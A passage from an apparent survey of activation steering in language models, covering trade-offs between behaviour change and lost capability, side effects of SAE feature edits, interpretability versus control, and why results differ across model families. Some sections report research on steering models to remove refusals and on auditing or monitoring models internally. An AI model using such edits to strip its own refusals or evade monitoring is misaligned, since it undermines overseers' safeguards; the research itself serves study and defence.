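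The study looks for a behaviour–capability frontier, meaning the largest change in behaviour available for a given loss of ability:

1. Choose the layer where steering changes the behaviour most, without looking at other abilities.
2. At that layer, test each strength on three benchmarks of knowledge, science and common sense. Keep a strength only if the pessimistic end of the 95% confidence interval stays within the allowed loss on every benchmark.
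3. Of the strengths that remain, choose the one with the largest effect on the behaviour.
4. Fix the layer and strength, then test both the behaviour and the benchmarks on new questions.

The tests covered 56 cases, combining seven behaviours, two directions and four models. When the allowed loss of ability was 1 percentage point, no useful edit strength qualified in 32 cases. Of the other 24, only 9 kept both the effect and the abilities on new questions. With a 3-point limit, 40 of 55 edits passed, and with a 5-point limit, 43 of 56 did. The behavioural effect usually survived. At the 1-point limit, edits failed most often because the model lost too much ability. Some of these failures may be statistical noise, since a confidence interval from about 1,500 questions is wide compared with a 1-point limit.

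The edits also damaged abilities outside the three benchmarks. With the 3-point limit, accuracy on arithmetic word problems fell by an average of 10.2 points. The test had only 64 questions, so the fall was clear in 14 of the 56 individual cases. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%.

The loss in predicting Wikipedia text had a rank correlation of 0.82 with η. Every edit used a single direction at a single layer, so differences in the size of the unit can't explain this. Within each model, the correlation ranged from 0.56 to 0.91. These correlations are strong evidence that a longer push does more damage, although the edits also differed in behaviour and direction.

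Raj then tested whether any vector of the same length would change the behaviour. The controls were random vectors of that length, vectors from the same examples with the labels shuffled, and random vectors scaled to alter predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did. The real vectors shifted the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, while the three controls barely shifted it.

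The control with equal disturbance turns the matched-effect comparison round, since it holds the side effect fixed and compares the effect on the target. For the same disturbance, the learned direction achieved far more. Distance therefore matters for the damage, while direction largely determines how much useful change that damage buys. (The controls measured only the target behaviour, so we don't know how the random vectors would have affected the benchmarks.)

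### Capability loss from SAE features

An SAE feature is a very small unit, but steering with one can do a lot of damage. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet, most of them related to social bias or politics, at strengths from −20 to 20. Accuracy on general and medical knowledge held up fairly well between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The range was about the same for all 29 features, which suggests that the loss depended more on steering strength than on the choice of feature.

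Within the safe range, changing features still affected unrelated behaviour. Raising a feature for discussions of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased the model's measured gender bias by 10% and its age bias by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by 22%, compared with 4% for a feature about immigration itself. Some side effects were welcome, such as a 17% fall in age bias from a feature for "multiple perspectives". Testing only accuracy would have missed all of these changes.

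Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, found much larger losses with Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. Auto Steer takes a description of a behaviour, generates contrasting examples, and uses them to choose several SAE features and set their values. The researchers used it to steer two Llama models towards 14 behaviours, such as being funny or concise, while the models answered 171 multiple-choice questions. A judge model scored behaviour and coherence, each out of 5.

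| Method | 8B: behaviour | 8B: coherence | 8B: accuracy | 70B: behaviour | 70B: coherence | 70B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 4.6 | 64.1% | 3.1 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| Prompting | 3.0 | 4.6 | 66.2% | 3.1 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| Auto Steer | 3.3 | 2.2 | 46.3% | 3.6 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
| Both | 3.9 | 2.5 | 52.9% | 3.3 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

The damage varied a lot between behaviours. Accuracy was still 60.8% when Auto Steer made the smaller model concise, but fell to 24.7%, about chance for four-option questions, when it made the model "educational and accessible". Replies without a properly marked answer counted as wrong, so part of the fall may come from broken formatting.

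Sprejer and colleagues describe a fundamental trade-off between behaviour and capability, but they acknowledge that they tested only the default strength. Auto Steer produced both more of the behaviour and more damage than prompting, so the results don't compare the two methods' damage at the same level of behaviour. On the smaller model, combining Auto Steer with a prompt produced more of the behaviour and less damage than Auto Steer alone, so not all of Auto Steer's damage was necessary to produce the behaviour.

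In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), strengthening refusal features in a smaller model, Phi-3 Mini, also made it refuse more safe prompts and do worse on tests of factual recall and reasoning. The model never refused a question on those tests, so refusals don't explain the lower scores.

These three studies show that editing a small unit can do serious damage, so small edits aren't safe by default. They don't show that editing a larger unit would have done less damage, because none of them compares SAE features with a larger unit at equal effect.

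### Changes to other safety behaviours

Knowledge tests can miss the side effects that matter most for safety. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, steered three models to remove refusals, reduce hallucination or reduce bias, then measured the effects on the other safety-related behaviours. The models were Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and the tests came from 18 datasets. Siu and colleagues call the unintended change entanglement:

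entanglement = √(average squared change over the datasets for other behaviours).

If four other datasets change by 0, 0, 0 and 0.2, the entanglement is 0.1, the same as if all four had changed by 0.1. Squaring gives large changes more weight. It also counts improvements as much as harm, so entanglement measures how much else changes, not whether the model gets worse.

Reasoning barely changed, with entanglement below 2%. Moral judgements, political views, and social behaviours such as flattering users and encouraging them to prolong conversations changed much more. On Llama, average entanglement for these groups exceeded 10%. Reducing hallucination moved political answers to the left in Gemma and to the right in Llama. A developer who checked only reasoning would have concluded that most of these edits had few side effects.

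All five methods use one direction per layer but apply it at different places. DIM and ACE are the most useful pair to compare here, since both start from a difference-in-means vector. DIM removes the component along this vector at every layer, including at the outputs of the attention blocks and MLPs. ACE edits only one layer, where it sets the component to an average value from the contrasting examples.

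Siu and colleagues divide each method's effectiveness by its entanglement, so a higher ratio is better. For removing refusals, the single-layer method had the better ratio on Llama, 7.9 to 6.7, and on Qwen, 9.7 to 4.6. For reducing bias, the every-layer method did better on all three models, for example 6.9 to 2.2 on Qwen. The order should not reverse between tasks if editing fewer layers reliably does less damage. But the two methods also differ in how they change the component, and a weak edit can have a high ratio, so we can conclude little about granularity from the comparison.

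Changing how researchers choose settings had a clearer effect. By default, Siu and colleagues discard any combination of layer and strength that changes the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Without this filter, and with the same unit of intervention, steering against refusal and hallucination became more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled.

They also tried steering only when a prompt resembled the kind they wanted to affect. For refusal, this was about as effective as steering without the filter, while entanglement stayed close to the filtered level. This is a reasonable matched-effect result, and it supports a different way of doing less, which is to steer on fewer prompts. The filter worked less well for bias, because prompts about bias look so much like ordinary ones that the edit was applied to some ordinary prompts too.

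### Editing fewer tokens

Researchers can also steer only some of the tokens in a reply. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) combined ten SAE features into one steering direction and added it at each token with probability p, so at p = 0.5 they steered about half the tokens. They used this in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B to reduce toxicity and to make text fearful or sad.

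On Llama, steering half the tokens achieved over 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering all of them. Steering for either emotion required a larger share of tokens, reaching over 75% of the full effect by the point where 70% of tokens were steered. In the toxicity test on Gemma, perplexity and repetition rose steadily as the share of steered tokens increased.

How much steering is redundant depends on the task. On Gemma, steering half the tokens (p = 0.5) reduced toxicity by 0.237, and steering 90% of them (p = 0.9) reduced it by only slightly more, 0.263. But the probability of fear rose above its unsteered level by 0.108 at p = 0.5 and by more than twice as much, 0.251, at p = 0.9.

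These results don't show that steering fewer tokens is better than steering all of them more gently. The researchers chose the steering strength with every token steered, setting it just below the point where fluency collapsed, and kept it fixed as they lowered p. At that strength the effect had begun to level off, so steering every token less strongly might have preserved as much fluency for the same small loss of effect.

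Eshraghi and colleagues also found that the best steering strength rises as the share of steered tokens falls. They describe strength and share as partly interchangeable, since increasing either moves the residual stream further from its normal values. If one edit pushes every token by 1 and another pushes half of them by 2, the total movement is equal. But if damage grows with the square of each push, the average damage is 1 for the first edit and 0.5 × 2² = 2 for the second, so sparse steering would do more harm. It could do less harm if damage levels off for large pushes, or if the untouched tokens help the model recover.

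The position of the steered tokens may also matter. On Gemma, steering a block of up to 32 tokens at the start (about 27% of tokens overall) reduced toxicity by 0.230, while scattering the edit over about 29% of tokens reduced it by 0.193. This difference is small relative to the reported variation, and the early block's advantage disappeared when larger shares of tokens were steered.

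## Whether a unit that is easy to interpret is also a good control

People can often say what a small unit represents, but this does not show that it is the right unit to adjust, because being readable, being located and being a control are different properties. A unit is readable if its activity predicts a concept. It is located if the behaviour depends on its normal activity, so that removing or replacing that activity changes the behaviour. It is a control if changing it reliably produces the behaviour someone wants.

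The three-unit network from the dispute over learned subspaces shows that how easily a unit can be read doesn't determine whether it controls the output. The first unit is perfectly readable, but the output doesn't depend on it. The second is always zero, so there is nothing to read and zeroing it changes nothing, but raising it raises the output. Both reading and the usual tests of location would miss this control. The neuron that switched Qwen3-4B to Chinese is a similar case in a real model, since it ranked near the bottom for sensitivity to small changes.

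Finding a unit that a behaviour depends on doesn't guarantee that the unit can be used to control it. Suppose a model apologises only when one unit signals a complaint and another signals that the complaint is fair. Zeroing either unit stops the apologies, but raising one doesn't produce an apology if the other is inactive. If both units also responded to unrelated texts, as polysemantic neurons do, they would be hard to interpret as well.

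*Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) proposes six tests for a control:

- whether the edit can reach the target behaviour
- whether reversing the edit reverses the effect
- how the effect changes with the strength
- whether feedback from the results can guide the strength to a chosen target
- whether other behaviour stays the same
- whether the edit works on new inputs

A unit could pass all six without anyone knowing what it represents.

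### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, gave an early warning that location and control can diverge. They edited weights rather than activations, so the result applies to steering only by analogy. They studied simple facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and located each fact with a method called causal tracing:

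1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record its internal vectors.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the tokens for "The Space Needle". In this example, the probability of "Seattle" falls from 0.923 to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the recorded vectors at a few neighbouring layers, and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

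If restoring some layers brought the probability back to 0.47, the tracing effect there would be about a half.

They then replaced each fact with a false one using ROME, which makes a rank-one change to the weights of one MLP. They scored each edit by the rise in the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. If facts are easiest to change where they are stored, edits should score higher at layers with larger tracing effects.

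Larger tracing effects did not predict more successful edits. Across 652 facts, the correlation between tracing effect and edit score was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

The contrast between these percentages is less striking than it looks. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from poor results at the last layer, leaving little for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it still added at most 3.2 percentage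 points.

Tracing helped most when the editing task copied its set-up, with noise added to the subject and the true answer as the goal. Even then it added only about 3 points. Hase and colleagues suggest that a model builds up information over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what others contribute. Tracing shows where the information normally travels, but it doesn't show where an edit can replace it. They still see some use in tracing because it drew attention to the subject's last token, and ROME works better on average when it targets that token.

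A component that looks important in the activations may only gather or amplify a signal from elsewhere. To distinguish such components from the source of the signal, Sun and colleagues later copied the weights of one head or neuron at a time from a model trained to follow instructions into its base model, and measured how far this moved the base model's activations towards a direction for following instructions. The results suggest that some early components supply the signal, heads in the middle layers collect and route it, and later components turn it into a reply.

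These scores also helped them merge specialised models into one. Location may have been useful here because the localisation test and the merging task both concerned which weights to copy. In steering, Izawa and colleagues first located style modulation heads and then successfully used them as controls. Location can therefore be a good guide to control, but confirming this requires testing the actual edit.

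### Whether more interpretable dictionaries steer better

SAE features are the units people most often choose for their readability. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether readability predicts control by training 90 SAEs across three models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B), five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity.

For the interpretability score, a language model wrote a description of a feature from some examples, then predicted which other texts would activate the feature. The score is the share of correct predictions, so it doesn't measure how well the feature steers the model. The researchers measured steering with the *AxBench* score on 100 features from each SAE.

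The rankings of SAEs by interpretability and by steering performance had a Kendall correlation of 0.298. This is the share of SAE pairs ordered the same way in both rankings minus the share ordered differently. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE in a pair was also better at steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features per token. It was slightly negative in the two groups with the most active features. Each group had only 15 SAEs, and only the sparsest group's result was clearly distinguishable from chance.

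These scores compare whole dictionaries, so a developer can't use them to judge whether the more readable of two features in the same dictionary will steer better. The interpretability score is also a weak measure of what a model has learned. Heap et al. (2026) conclude in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that high average scores don't guarantee that an SAE has found features the model learned and uses in its computation.

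Wang and colleagues then tried choosing features by their effect, without asking what they mean. They strengthened each feature, looked at the k most likely next tokens, and computed

C = −(average of log p over those k tokens).

They preferred features that changed C the most in either direction. On Qwen, this raised the average steering score from 0.171 to 0.399, compared with 0.292 for features chosen by output score. They report an average improvement of 52.52% over choosing by output score, but their averages for the three models imply improvements of 13% to 41%. They also tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the group that steered best, so some of the gain over unselected features may be luck.

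The paper's most quoted conclusion is that interpretability stops predicting steering once the best features have been selected, but its evidence doesn't show this. The evidence is a correlation of −0.07 between interpretability and the percentage gain from selection, which shows only that more interpretable SAEs don't benefit more from selection. Interpretability could still predict the final score. Suppose selection doubles the scores of two SAEs, from 0.1 to 0.2 and from 0.2 to 0.4. Both gain 100%, so interpretability can't predict the gain, but the SAE that started with the higher score still has the higher score.

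### Reading and writing in different directions

*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) tested several methods of interpreting a model by using each one to edit the model. The methods included SAEs, linear probes, the logit lens and the tuned lens. The logit lens applies the model's final matrix to an earlier residual-stream vector to see which tokens score highest, and the tuned lens does the same after a trained linear adjustment. To edit with a lens, the researchers raised the score of a token such as "coffee" and converted the scores back into a residual-stream vector with an approximate inverse of the matrix.

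The experiment tested whether edits could bring ten simple topics, including coffee, chess and yoga, into replies to 210 open-ended prompts. An edit succeeded if the topic word appeared in the next 30 tokens. The length of each change was measured relative to the length of the original vector so that methods could be compared fairly.

In all four models, the probes perfectly distinguished texts with a topic from texts without it, on both training and test examples. Yet steering along the probes' weights required much larger edits than steering with the lenses. The accurate MLP probes in the sycophancy study gave much the same result. Bhalla and colleagues think that probes often learn accidental differences between the two sets of texts, which can be enough to classify the texts without influencing what the model writes next.

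SAE features also did worse than the lenses, partly because of their labels. One feature labelled as references to coffee sometimes responded to beans and coffee beans instead, so strengthening it only sometimes made the model mention coffee. The edit also put the SAEs at a disadvantage by passing on their imperfect reconstruction of the activation without adding the error back.

Bhalla and colleagues also compared the directions in which the methods moved the activations. SAE features, probes and steering vectors moved them in somewhat similar directions. The lens edits were nearly perpendicular to the SAE edits, even when both succeeded. The researchers speculate that SAEs, probes and steering vectors mostly capture the text the model has already read, while the lenses capture what it is about to write. If so, a direction that is good for detecting a concept can be quite different from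 one that is good for producing it.

The test favours the lenses because it counts appearances of a word, and a lens feature is that word's own token. No token could serve as a lens feature for the French language, so the researchers couldn't try the lenses on it. Prompting the model to discuss the topic gave a better combination of success and coherence than any of the interpretability methods.

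### Explaining a steering vector through its effects on heads

Instead of editing the units that people can read, researchers can steer with a whole-layer vector and use finer units to explain what the vector does. *What Drives Representation Steering?* uses this approach to study refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B.

The study treats the model as a network of connections between its heads, MLPs and final output. It compares a run with steering to a run without it and estimates how much each connection contributes to the difference. It then keeps the steered values on the most important connections and resets the others. About 10% of the connections recovered 85% of the effect on the model's next-token preferences, and the rest had almost no effect on their own.

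This is a small share of the model but still a lot to explain. It amounts to about 900 connections in Gemma, 13,500 in Llama and 16,100 in Qwen.

Vectors from three different procedures also used roughly 90% or more of the same connections when applied at the same layer, although their cosine similarities were only 0.10 to 0.42. Two vectors that point in quite different directions can therefore work by much the same mechanism.

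Most of the effect travels through the information that attention heads carry and through the MLPs. Blocking changes to the information in the heads reduced steering performance by 64% on average. Removing the vector's direct input to the MLPs reduced it by 45%, compared with about 9% for freezing where the heads attend. (These effects overlap, so they needn't add up to 100%.)

An attention head multiplies the information it carries by fixed matrices, so a given steering vector always makes the same direct contribution through that head, apart from a scaling factor. The vector can therefore be split into readable parts. The researchers calculated this contribution for the important heads and used the logit lens to see which words it favoured.

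A steering vector's contribution through a head can be readable even when the vector itself is not. Suppose the vector is (5, 1), and the word "never" lies along the second axis. The vector points mostly along the first axis, so the lens would show unrelated words. A head that drops the first coordinate and triples the second turns the vector into (0, 3), which favours "never". In Gemma, the lens showed meaningless words for one trained vector, but it showed words related to refusal and harm for the vector's contributions through several heads.

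One head in Gemma worked against the steering, and its words made sense only with the sign reversed. The researchers suggest that superposition may force a vector to weaken a concept in some heads to strengthen it in others, which a label for the whole vector would not show.

The words in the main figures are selections from each head's top 20, so the parts look tidier there than they are. Still, removing the direct contributions through the heads reduced steering performance by 47%, which is causal evidence for the explanation. The study covers only one concept and doesn't explain in detail what the MLPs do. It also doesn't show that steering the readable parts separately would work better than adding the original vector.

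### Units that change from run to run

An explanation in terms of small units is less convincing if another run of the same method would have found different units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and the same text in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one, making the pairs as similar as possible. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

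Two SAEs with 32,000 features shared 42% of them on the small model Pythia 160M, but two with 131,000 features shared only 30% on Llama 3 8B. Training more SAEs produced matches for more features, but only slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE still had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but its closest partner in another SAE had a completely different meaning. Shared features had higher interpretability scores on average, so a good label is some evidence of stability but doesn't guarantee it.

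Overlap fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. It was also higher for SAEs trained with a penalty on the sum of their activations than for SAEs that keep a fixed number of features active.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* partly defends SAEs. It finds that the features that reappear across runs carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. An auditor could therefore give more weight to stable features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that researchers should report consistency between runs alongside reconstruction and sparsity, which would make stable features easier to identify.

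Instability is a bigger problem for explanation than for control. A feature that steers well will still do so even if no other SAE contains it. But instability makes it harder to claim that the feature is one of the model's own units, or that a search of one SAE's dictionary has found every feature relevant to a behaviour.

Lists of important heads can also be fragile. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained a transformer with about 416 million parameters to choose the next step in simple logical proofs. They compared an ordinary version with one whose training kept 75% of the weights at zero. For each version, they listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in the circuit for a task.

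The average overlap between the two lists depended heavily on how the procedure broke ties, because many heads had equal scores. Overlap is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so two lists of ten with eight heads in common would score about 0.67. The average was 0.666 when the procedure took tied heads in a fixed order, but it fell to 0.028 when Sheng and Fu broke ties at random.

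Suppose heads 1 to 20 tie for ten places in both models. Breaking ties by lowest number selects heads 1 to 10 each time, so the models appear to agree perfectly. Breaking them at random would give only five shared heads on average.

Sheng and Fu also ranked heads with a separate method that had no ties at the cut-off. The overlap between the two models was 0.006, about what chance would give. This doesn't show that every ranking is arbitrary, because the two models may use different heads. Removing the weights this method ranked highest did more harm than removing matched random weights in 16 of 18 cases. The apparent agreement between the models came mainly from the tie-breaking rule. Ties should be rarer for scores that aren't whole-number counts, such as those Izawa and colleagues used to choose style modulation heads.

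### Using interpretable units to audit an edit

Even if a dense vector steers better than any readable unit, an auditor may need to know what else the edit contains. Readable directions can help with this. Xenos and colleagues built steering vectors from skewed examples, and comparing such a vector with a topic direction identified a specific fault. Removing that direction made the vector steer well again, which confirmed the fault.

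Xenos and colleagues knew in advance which unwanted topic to look for. Auditors often don't, and a dictionary of labelled features can suggest candidates that nobody had thought of. They should still check important features in a second SAE, and strengthen or remove them to see whether the behaviour changes as expected from their labels. A search that finds nothing suspicious is weaker evidence than one that finds something, because the dictionary may lack the relevant feature.

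The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved away from trying to explain whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to focus on breaking models down into interpretable components and describing how they interact. It now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

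Lindsey gives two reasons that concern reading more than steering. Newer models can solve more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so developers who read only the text may miss problems. Developers also need to investigate why a model misbehaved, which often depends on what it was representing internally when it acted. To establish a cause, they have to show that changing the suspected unit would have changed the behaviour. A monitor needs only a unit that reliably signals the problem, even if steering with that unit has no effect.

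## Why results differ between model families

Most comparisons so far cover one to three models, and the results often differ between models. Editing attention heads, for example, clearly reduced sycophancy in Llama but may have done little in Gemma. The models may work differently inside, or researchers may have unintentionally treated them differently.

### DoLa on ten models

In the broadest test, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025, *Steering off Course*) applied three methods to up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Earlier studies had tried these methods on only a few models.

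One of the methods, DoLa, changes the model's final predictions and leaves its activations alone. It uses the logit lens to read a prediction from an earlier layer, choosing the layer whose prediction differs most from the final one. It then favours the tokens whose probability has risen most since that layer. This is based on the idea that factual knowledge emerges in the later layers, so a token whose probability rises there is more likely to be true.

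Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa on ten models from seven families. On TruthfulQA, the share of questions where the model preferred the correct answer rose from 26% to 32% for the original Llama 7B and from 23% to 26% for Pythia 6.9B. The DoLa paper had also used models from the original Llama family. The share stayed the same for five models and fell for three, though Da Silva and colleagues' appendix gives slightly different figures, in which Qwen 2 7B gains instead of losing. On a test of choosing the true continuation of a news story, Llama 7B gained five points, Pythia lost three, and no other model changed by more than one.

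Part of DoLa's original improvement on Llama 7B came from a scoring error that rewarded long answers. With the error, DoLa raised one TruthfulQA measure from 0.41 to 0.62. Adding a constant to every token's score without using DoLa raised it just as much. With correct scoring, DoLa reached 0.52.

DoLa assumes that a model's knowledge of a fact builds up gradually over the layers. In many of these models, the probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers both stayed low and then jumped at the same layer, so comparing the final layer with an earlier one gave little information about which answer was right.

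### Function vectors and task vectors

The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, edit activations. A model that reads "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:" can infer the task and answer "Lima". Both methods are meant to compress the worked examples into one vector, so that with this vector the model gives the same answer when the prompt is only "Peru:".

Todd and colleagues (2024) introduced function vectors, which researchers build from attention heads:

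1. Run the model on many prompts that each contain ten worked examples of the task, and average each head's output.
2. Run it on prompts whose examples are random pairs that don't reveal the task. Replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much more likely the correct answer becomes.
3. Keep the n heads with the largest effects, and add up their averages to get a vector v.
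4. Give the model a prompt with no examples, and add λv to the residual stream at one layer, where λ is the steering strength.

A task vector is simpler than a function vector. The researcher records the residual stream at one layer while the model processes five worked examples, then replaces the stream at the same layer in the new prompt with that recording. This overwrites the stream's entire contents at that layer, whereas a function vector adds only the selected attention heads' outputs.

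Da Silva and colleagues used 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translation. They divided each edited model's accuracy by its accuracy with five worked examples. The table gives the percentage of model–task pairs that reached various shares of the five-example accuracy:

| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, usual settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
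| Function vectors, full search | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
| Task vectors | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

With the usual settings, the method built from heads did worse than replacing the whole layer, but after a full search it did better. The amount of tuning can therefore reverse a comparison between units of intervention, although the two methods also ran on slightly different sets of models.

The full search tried eight numbers of heads and eight strengths at every layer, which is over 2,000 settings for a model with 32 layers. Da Silva and colleagues report the best result on the same 50 word pairs they searched on, so the successes are somewhat inflated. The failures are more convincing, because for about a quarter of the model–task pairs, no setting reached even half of the five-example accuracy.

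Function vectors rest on the assumption that a few attention heads carry most of the information about a task. This held for GPT-J, the model Todd and colleagues had studied most. On capital cities, a vector from just 2 of its 448 heads worked nearly as well as any. In Mistral 7B v0.3, the vector for the same task didn't work at all until it included 128 of the 1,024 heads, and accuracy kept rising up to 512. The number of heads needed also varied by task, with translation from English usually taking more than translation into English.

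Both methods also depend on the model responding to the vector at some layer. Some models didn't respond at any layer, and the best layer varied widely between models and tasks.

### Where Llama and Qwen agree

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) found that behaviours that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in another, quite different model. Steering may therefore be more predictable across models than the results above suggest.

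"Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors" applied contrastive activation addition to Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat on 40 sets of two-option questions. For each set, it measured how fast each model's preference for the answer showing the behaviour grew as the steering strength increased. The rank correlation between the two models' growth rates was 0.77. It fell to 0.59 when the prompt also included instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour.

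Changing the prompt also changed the order of the behaviours within each model. The correlation between the orders under the original and altered prompts was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Llama's and Qwen's orders on the original prompts were about as similar as Qwen's orders before and after the prompt changed.

Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset rather than the model. This holds for the order of behaviours but doesn't cover how steerable each model is overall. If three behaviours had slopes of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 in one model and 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 in another, the correlation between the models would be perfect even though the second was half as steerable. Some of the agreement between models may also come from quirks of the questions, since steering often worked better towards one answer word, such as "Yes", than towards the other.

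*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), a newer benchmark, steered Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards targets at three levels of detail. On Gemma, difference-in-means vectors scored 2.76 for the broadest targets and 0.07 for the most specific ones, while prompting stayed around 3. The other two models showed similar trends. In this benchmark, the target's level of detail affected scores far more than the model family did.

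Function vectors and DoLa depend on particular mechanisms, such as a few dominant heads or gradually rising probabilities, whereas a difference-in-means vector needs only a usable direction. This may be why results vary less between model families in the studies of difference-in-means vectors.

### How widely a behaviour is spread over heads

If one model concentrates a task in a few heads and another spreads it over hundreds, an edit to a few heads will work in the first and fail in the second. GPT-J and Mistral fit this description. The strength of the edit is unlikely to explain their difference, because Da Silva and colleagues searched over strengths as well as numbers of heads.

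Head size explains very little of the difference between GPT-J and Mistral. Each GPT-J head works with 256 numbers and each Mistral head with 128, so one GPT-J head might be equivalent to two Mistral heads, but the gap is 2 heads against 128. Da Silva and colleagues compared models by number of layers and heads, type of attention, vocabulary size and several other features, and found no pattern that predicted where the methods would fail.

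*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), a later study of function vectors, gives some support to the idea that few heads matter. It tested heads one at a time and found that most had almost no effect on the answer, while a few had a measurable one. But the task could still be spread across many heads. If 100 heads each contribute a little, restoring one may have no visible effect even though restoring all of them brings back the answer.

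A model's family is also a poor guide to how concentrated a behaviour is. Izawa and colleagues found that the heads that control style were mostly in one layer of Qwen2.5-7B but spread over several layers of Qwen3-30B.

Grouped-query attention, in which several heads share part of their computation, might complicate edits to heads in newer models. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) found neighbouring heads in Gemma-2 9B with opposite effects on an arithmetic task, and suggests that sharing may encourage such pairs. Strengthening one head of a pair would leave the other's opposing effect in place. This hypothesis is so far based on a single model, and Da Silva and colleagues saw no general difference between models with and without grouped-query attention.

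### The scale of the activations

There is much stronger evidence that models differ in the length of their residual-stream vectors. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) measured five layers in three models and found that these vectors were 4.8 to 20.1 times as long in GPT-J and Pythia as in Llama at the same layer.

The same steering strength can be a large edit in one model and a tiny one in another, because the norm of the residual stream varies between models. Suppose the norm is 20 in one model and 200 in another, and we add a vector of norm 10. The added vector is half the size of the stream in the first model and a twentieth in the second. A researcher could easily mistake this difference in scale for resistance to steering in the second model.

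In *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral reasoning, a steering strength of 2 in Llama and 60 in Qwen gave pushes of the same length relative to each model's residual stream, and their effects were similar. Much of the difference in strength came from storing Qwen's weights with four bits each, which increased the length of its residual stream from about 50 to about 430. An apparent difference between model families can therefore come from how someone loaded the model.

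Comparing steering strengths for SAE features across model families also requires care. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used strengths of 8 to 14 for features in Llama and 200 to 1,200 for features in Gemma. It attributes the gap mainly to the two SAEs' different conventions for the lengths of their directions. But its printed formula divides each direction by its length before adding it, so the conventions should not affect the strength needed. If the code follows the formula, larger activations in Gemma are a more likely explanation.

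One remedy is to express strength as a fraction of the stream's length, but researchers still have to decide which tokens to average over. In Llama-3.1-8B, the stream at the very first token reaches about 310 times its normal length in an early layer, according to *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026). If one token in 100 has length 310 and the others have length 1, the average is about 4. A push set to 20% of that average would be over 80% of the stream's length at most tokens.

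### Gemma's normalisation

An average length is less useful if lengths vary a lot within a model. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, compared seven models and found that the length of the stream at the last prompt token varied much more between prompts in Gemma-2-9B than in the Llama and Qwen models. Adding a fixed vector would therefore be a much stronger edit on some prompts than on others. Xenos and colleagues avoid this problem by scaling each edit to the length of the token's own activation.

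Aparin and Gaintseva suspect that the variation comes from Gemma's normalisation. Most of the other models normalise only each block's input, whereas Gemma also normalises the block's output before adding it to the residual stream. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* reports that removing this extra step from Gemma-3 models made the stream collapse. These models clearly depend on the step, but removing part of a trained network often breaks it, and the experiment didn't involve steering.

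Da Silva and colleagues would probably have missed this explanation in their comparison of architectures, because they list the type of normalisation each model uses but not where in the block it happens.

### Post-training and distillation

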